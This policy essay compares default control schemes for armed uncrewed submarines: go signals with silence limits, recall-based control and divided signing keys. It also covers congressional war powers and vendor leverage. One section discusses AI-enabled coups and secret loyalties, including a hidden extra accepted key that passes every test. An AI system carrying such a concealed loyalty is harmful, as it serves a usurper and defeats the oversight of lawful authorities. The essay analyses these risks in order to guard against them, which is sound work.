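| Leaders change their minds | They stop the signals, and authority lapses within the silence limit | They need a recall to get through |
| Leaders are dead or cut off | The mission ends unless someone else with a valid key renews it | Their last order stands |
| A usurper seizes the signalling system | The usurper needs the keys to keep the mission going | The usurper only has to block the recall |
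| Officers refuse to transmit | A mission that leaders still want ends | A mission that leaders want to stop goes on |

Positive control, under which the mission continues only if it receives a go signal, works clearly better when leaders change their minds. But withholding the signal is a slow way to stop a mission, and a ceasefire can collapse in three days, so leaders should also send a recall.

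### Leaders who expect to be cut off

When a president dies, lawful authority passes to a successor. In NSPM-11, its June memorandum on military AI, the White House defines the chain of command as a "properly designated succession of individuals". The default determines whether the successor needs a key to continue the patrol (positive control) or to stop it (continue-unless-recalled). Leaders who want a patrol to continue after their deaths can sign a longer authorization before it sails.

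Leaders who fear losing contact may give away control beforehand. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, studied this with a wargame that 580 people played in 115 teams. Each team of four to six acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a crisis with an equally strong neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirred up an uprising and seized a disputed region. In the second, it invaded and was considering a nuclear first strike.

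The researchers randomly assigned teams to four groups. One group had a cyber weapon that could cut the neighbour's nuclear command network, another learned that the neighbour had such a weapon against theirs, a third had both the weapon and the vulnerability, and a control group had neither.

Many teams responded to the vulnerability by letting lower commanders launch nuclear weapons on their own authority, or by automating the launch. One team told its commanders to retaliate even if only the command network had been successfully attacked, so a computer break-in could have set off a nuclear strike. Another planned to announce that every nuclear site could launch by itself if the country suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war. These teams made their weapons depend less on an unreliable link, as a navy would if it dropped its silence limit.

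Schneider and colleagues quote such plans but do not count them, so "many" is hard to interpret. Other results suggest that players were more cautious than panicked. No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 9% did, and all of them had the cyber weapon. Among players whose teams had only the vulnerability, 60% in the first scenario and 48% in the second thought it had made their side more restrained about nuclear use. Doubts about the link seem to have made players slower to use nuclear weapons but, in some teams, more willing to give up control over them.

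The design probably made delegation look more attractive than it would to leaders in office. The researchers deliberately gave the neighbour's cyber weapon a high chance of success, which they regard as a worst case. No opponent or umpire responded to the teams' plans, so nobody who automated a launch had to deal with an accident. But delegating control of a torpedo is much less frightening than delegating control of a nuclear missile, and real cabinets might do it more readily. A government that has chosen positive control could therefore abandon it just before a war, when ministers start to doubt the communications link.

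### Seized transmitters and refused orders

Coup plotters can try to block an order to stop fighting. On the night of 14 August 1945, Emperor Hirohito recorded a speech announcing Japan's surrender, to be broadcast at noon the next day. Officers led by Major Kenji Hatanaka killed the commander of the Imperial Guards, forged orders under his official seal, occupied the palace and searched it for the recording. They failed to find it, and the broadcast went ahead. Because Japan's forces would fight on until told to stop, the plotters needed only to block one broadcast. If the forces had needed a fresh order every few days to keep fighting, the plotters would have had to keep producing convincing ones.

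They might have managed that for a while, because they had the general's seal. Positive control likewise protects lawful leaders' authority only if they hold the keys. A usurper who controls a submarine's transmitters can end its patrol, but needs the keys as well to prolong it. With both, the usurper can renew the patrol indefinitely, because the submarine will accept each signal as genuine.

Even then, positive control gives the lawful government a chance to stop the patrol. The usurper must renew the go signal every few days, which takes a key, a transmitter and probably some cooperative officers. Loyal forces could bomb the transmitter or jam their own submarine and wait for the silence limit to run out. Under continue-unless-recalled, neither action would stop the patrol, and bombing the transmitter would also destroy a means of recalling it.

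Under positive control, officers who refuse to transmit can end a patrol that the government lawfully wants, much as a usurper with transmitters but no keys could. This is a real drawback, though a three-day grace period gives the government time to replace the officers. Under continue-unless-recalled, officers who refuse to send a recall can keep a cancelled mission going, and the submarine might attack while the government is replacing them.

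Officers are sometimes right to disobey, because their leaders have ordered something unlawful. They can stop the craft under positive control by not sending the go signal, but under continue-unless-recalled they would have to send an unauthorized recall, which is closer to mutiny and takes more nerve. An uncrewed submarine has nobody aboard to refuse an unlawful order, so it matters more that people ashore can refuse.

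### One key holder or several

A navy can make the keys harder to seize by dividing authority among several people. Suppose a 30-day patrol needs four signed weekly renewals, and one late renewal ends the mission. Suppose also that each key holder signs on time 98% of the time, independently of the others.

| Who must sign | Missions that a late renewal ends | Keys a usurper needs to renew | Holders who must refuse to stop it |
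|---|---|---|---|
| A single holder | 8% | 1 | 1 |
| Any one of three | 0.003% | 1 | 3 |
| Any two of three | 0.5% | 2 | 2 |
| All three | 22% | 3 | 1 |

If *n* people hold keys and *k* of them must sign to renew the mission, a usurper needs *k* keys to continue it, and *n* − *k* + 1 refusals stop it. Requiring one more signature means a usurper needs one more key, but it also takes one fewer refusal to stop the mission. If everyone must sign, any one holder can stop it.

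Requiring all three holders to sign is right for a strike that could start a war, but it would end too many ordinary patrols. More than a fifth would end because of a late signature, and an enemy could end one by killing or kidnapping a single official. Requiring two of the three signatures is a good compromise. A usurper would have to control two holders, the patrol would survive the death of one, and it would lapse far less often than with a single holder.

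The navy could also let any one of the three sign a recall, which would make the mission easy to stop even when the other two want to continue. One stubborn official or one stolen key could then halt a lawful mission. If the other two holders could overrule the recall by signing a new authorization, much as Minuteman launch centres can overrule an inhibit order, a lone holder could interrupt the mission but not end it.

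When a patrol continues unless recalled, requiring joint consent to recall it is dangerous, because a usurper who controlled one of the three holders could block the order and keep the patrol going. This default needs a recall that any one holder can send, though that carries the same risk from a stolen key.

This arithmetic doesn't help if one person can quickly dismiss and replace all three holders. The holders need some independence from one another. They could perhaps be a head of government, a defence minister and a senior officer whom neither of the other two can remove alone.

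Keys should also expire when their holders leave office. An American president's term ends at noon on 20 January. If the outgoing president sent a submarine out on 10 January with 30 days' authority, continue-unless-recalled would bind the craft to that order until 9 February unless the new president managed to recall it. If the outgoing president's signature were valid only until the handover, the mission would need the new president's approval to continue. A day or two of overlap between the old and new keys would prevent a slow handover from halting the whole fleet.

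### Forces loyal to one person

So far, anyone staging a coup has needed other people's help. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that advanced AI could remove that need, because military and government leaders could replace their personnel with AI systems "singularly loyal" to them.

Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a shorter account of the same work, lists two more risk factors. AI systems could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and a few people could gain exclusive access to AI capabilities useful for seizing power. The people most likely to attempt such a coup are leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials. It could happen even in an established democracy.

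The three risk factors concern whom a system obeys, not lost contact. They still matter to the choice of default, because two of the most likely kinds of plotter, heads of state and military officials, are people a navy would naturally give the keys to. A silence limit doesn't protect against a president who holds the only key and gives an unlawful order. Dividing the keys offers some protection, provided that people sign the renewals. A president who has replaced the other holders with obedient software can satisfy a two-out-of-three rule alone.

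Secret loyalty would be harder to deal with. On the submarine, it might be one line of software that accepts an extra key the navy doesn't know about. The craft would pass every test of its silence limit, since it would stop on time whenever the legitimate signals stopped. Only an inspection of the software, or a separate circuit that checks the keys, might expose it.

The concern is weaker for submarines than for some other forces, because submarines cannot arrest legislators or occupy a television station. Armed robots on land fit Forethought's scenario better, but they usually operate close enough to their commanders that long silences are rare. For a submarine fleet, the more plausible danger is that a leader uses it to start or prolong a war abroad against the wishes of everyone else with legal authority over the decision.

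### Congress and the 60-day clock

In the United States, Congress is one of those with a lawful say. The War Powers Resolution, which it passed over President Nixon's veto in 1973, contains versions of both defaults.

A president who sends forces into hostilities without authorization must report this to Congress within 48 hours. The hostilities must end within 60 days of the report unless Congress declares war or specifically authorizes them. Congress can therefore stop a war by doing nothing, as leaders can stop a mission under positive control by not sending a go signal.

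The law also let Congress recall forces at any time by concurrent resolution, which needs a simple majority in each chamber and does not go to the president. The Supreme Court undermined this power in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). An immigration law had let either chamber overrule the attorney general's decision to suspend a deportation, and the House had done so in Jagdish Chadha's case. The court held that Congress was in effect making law, so its decision had to pass both chambers and go to the president for signature or veto. A concurrent resolution skips that last step, and lawyers now widely regard the war powers version as unconstitutional, according to Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* (2026).

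Congress can still order an end to hostilities by joint resolution, but the president can veto it, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. PolitiFact reported in June that no war powers resolution had ever overcome a veto. A president can therefore continue a war with the support of just over a third of one chamber, even though starting one is supposed to require a majority in Congress. As long as the 60-day clock is running, it is a much stronger control than a resolution.

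The war with Iran tested both mechanisms in 2026. American forces began fighting on 28 February, and Trump ordered a ceasefire on 7 April. On 19 April an American destroyer fired on and disabled an Iranian ship, which marines then seized. On 1 May, as the 60 days ran out, Trump wrote to Congress that the hostilities had "terminated", but Just Security points out that the US Navy was still blockading Iranian ports. On 4 May American forces destroyed six Iranian speedboats. The fighting was intensifying again when the House voted in July to end the war, according to CBS News' *House again rebukes Trump on Iran, approving resolution to limit war powers* (2026).

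With the clock disputed, members of Congress tried the recall. IANS's *US Senate rejects Iran war-powers bid in first vote since midterms* (2026) gives most of the results for three concurrent resolutions:

| Resolution | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| H.Con.Res. 86 | Passed in June | Passed 50–48 on 23 June |
| H.Con.Res. 89 | Passed 214–208 on 23 July | Failed 49–50 on 24 September |
| H.Con.Res. 93 | Passed 220–204 on 15 September | Failed 48–51 on 19 November |

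The June vote was the first time since 1973 that both chambers had approved such a resolution, according to Senator Jack Reed's office. It did not end the war. A White House official said the resolution had no force of law and had passed only because two Republicans were absent. Legal experts told Al-Monitor (2026) that the question was unsettled. By November, Congress had voted on the war 21 times, according to a New York Times count cited in Xinhua's *U.S. Senate Republicans block war powers resolution seeking to end Iran war* (2026).

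The clock failed to stop the war because the president claimed the power to decide when it had stopped. Presidents of both parties have also treated attacks on the same enemy as separate incidents, each of which begins and ends before its 60 days are up, according to FCNL (2026), a Quaker lobbying group. Ronald Reagan's administration did this during at least ten months of clashes with Iran in 1987 and 1988. A submarine's silence limit would be just as weak if the officers it was meant to restrain could restart it by relabelling the mission.

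### Strikes with nobody in harm's way

Uncrewed weapons also let presidents argue that attacks without risk to American personnel are not "hostilities". On 2 September 2025 the Trump administration began bombing boats that it accused of smuggling drugs. It reported the first strike to Congress two days later, which set the clock to expire on 3 November. By 2 November it had carried out 15 strikes and killed 65 people, according to Just Security's *Dissecting the Trump Administration’s Effort to Circumvent the War Powers Resolution*.

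As the deadline approached, the administration told lawmakers that the law did not apply. A senior official told reporters that drones had carried out most of the strikes, from too far away for the boats' crews to endanger Americans, and that the operations therefore did "not rise to the level of 'hostilities'" (Washington Examiner, *Trump administration argues Caribbean strikes do not meet requirements*).

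Barack Obama's administration had made a similar case about Libya in 2011, against the advice of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. Its argument relied on limits to the mission, the exposure of American forces, the risk of escalation and the means used. The argument about the boats, as far as officials have described it, seems to need only the limit on exposure.

The history counts heavily against it. A House committee report on the 1973 law explains that Congress chose "hostilities" because it was broader than "armed conflict" and could cover a confrontation in which nobody had fired. Congress was also reacting to the aerial bombing of Cambodia. Later presidents, including Bill Clinton in 1998 and Trump himself in 2017 and 2018, reported missile strikes as hostilities even when the risk to American forces was minimal. Still, the executive branch has used a narrower definition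 since 1975, based on exchanges of fire between opposing units, and the strikes continued past the deadline.

If that argument holds, an American version of the submarine in the strait could sink ships for months without starting the clock, because it would have no crew at risk. The clock might start only when the enemy retaliated against people. Armed craft that can stay out for weeks would then weaken Congress's strongest means of stopping a war, whatever they do by default when they hear nothing.

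Suppose the 60-day clock does apply, and a submarine leaves on day 45 of a conflict for a 30-day patrol. If Congress has authorized nothing by day 60, a navy using continue-unless-recalled would have to reach the submarine by then to obey the law. If the submarine's orders instead expired on day 60, it would comply without receiving a message.

Congress could require such an end date for every armed uncrewed craft, and could define "hostilities" to include their attacks. The president could still sign a new authorization on day 59. Giving a congressional leader one of the keys would prevent that, but it would probably be unconstitutional under *Chadha*, since one legislator could then overrule the executive without a new law. Australia, which is buying the Ghost Sharks, has no equivalent time limit, and its government can send forces to war without a vote in parliament.

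### Companies that run the link or the software

Private companies have no lawful say in when a war ends, but they can gain practical influence over it. A firm that carries the go signals can refuse to transmit them, just as an officer can. The Starlink outages showed how many craft can depend on one network. Under positive control, the firm could end a patrol that the government wanted, and under continue-unless-recalled, it could block a recall. A firm that supplies software updates could do more, since it might change the silence limit or the list of keys the craft accepts.

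NSPM-11 is meant to end this kind of power. The White House instructs agencies to make sure that neither companies nor adversaries can block the use of an AI system on which American forces depend, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies are to cancel contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies, though they can grant waivers of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects these policies to become contract terms (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, 2026).

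The clause followed a dispute with Anthropic, whose models were the first of their kind on the military's classified networks. The company refused to drop contractual limits on using them for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and in February the administration designated it a supply-chain risk. Contract penalties take months to work, so they cannot help during a submarine's 30 days at sea. In October, Toh and Mullins (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement.

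Read strictly, the clause also conflicts with positive control. If a company's satellites carry the go signals, the company can prevent the use of the submarine by switching off the satellites. A satellite link may not count as part of an "AI system", which is what the clause applies to, but the memorandum includes networking in its definition of the "AI technology stack". The clause also covers adversaries, and any adversary with a good enough jammer can stop a craft that needs go signals. An official who took the clause literally might conclude that armed craft should continue unless recalled.

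That would be a poor reason to choose a default, especially since the same memorandum requires military AI to be controllable. The navy can reduce a company's power without giving up the silence limit. If the government holds the signing keys and sends each go signal through several networks, including its own, no single carrier can end the patrol or forge a renewal. The software supplier should not be able to update the craft after it sails.

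Elected leaders have a better claim than a company to decide when a mission ends. But Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, note that the dispute also raised the question of what the military may lawfully do with these systems. Nguyen argues that Congress should set those limits, and the memorandum leaves open who has the authority to set them. A ban on vendors' switches also helps a leader who is breaking the law as much as one who isn't, because a company that might have refused to help no longer can. Only the other key holders and the officers at the transmitters could then stop such a leader's submarines, and they are no check on a president who can replace them all.
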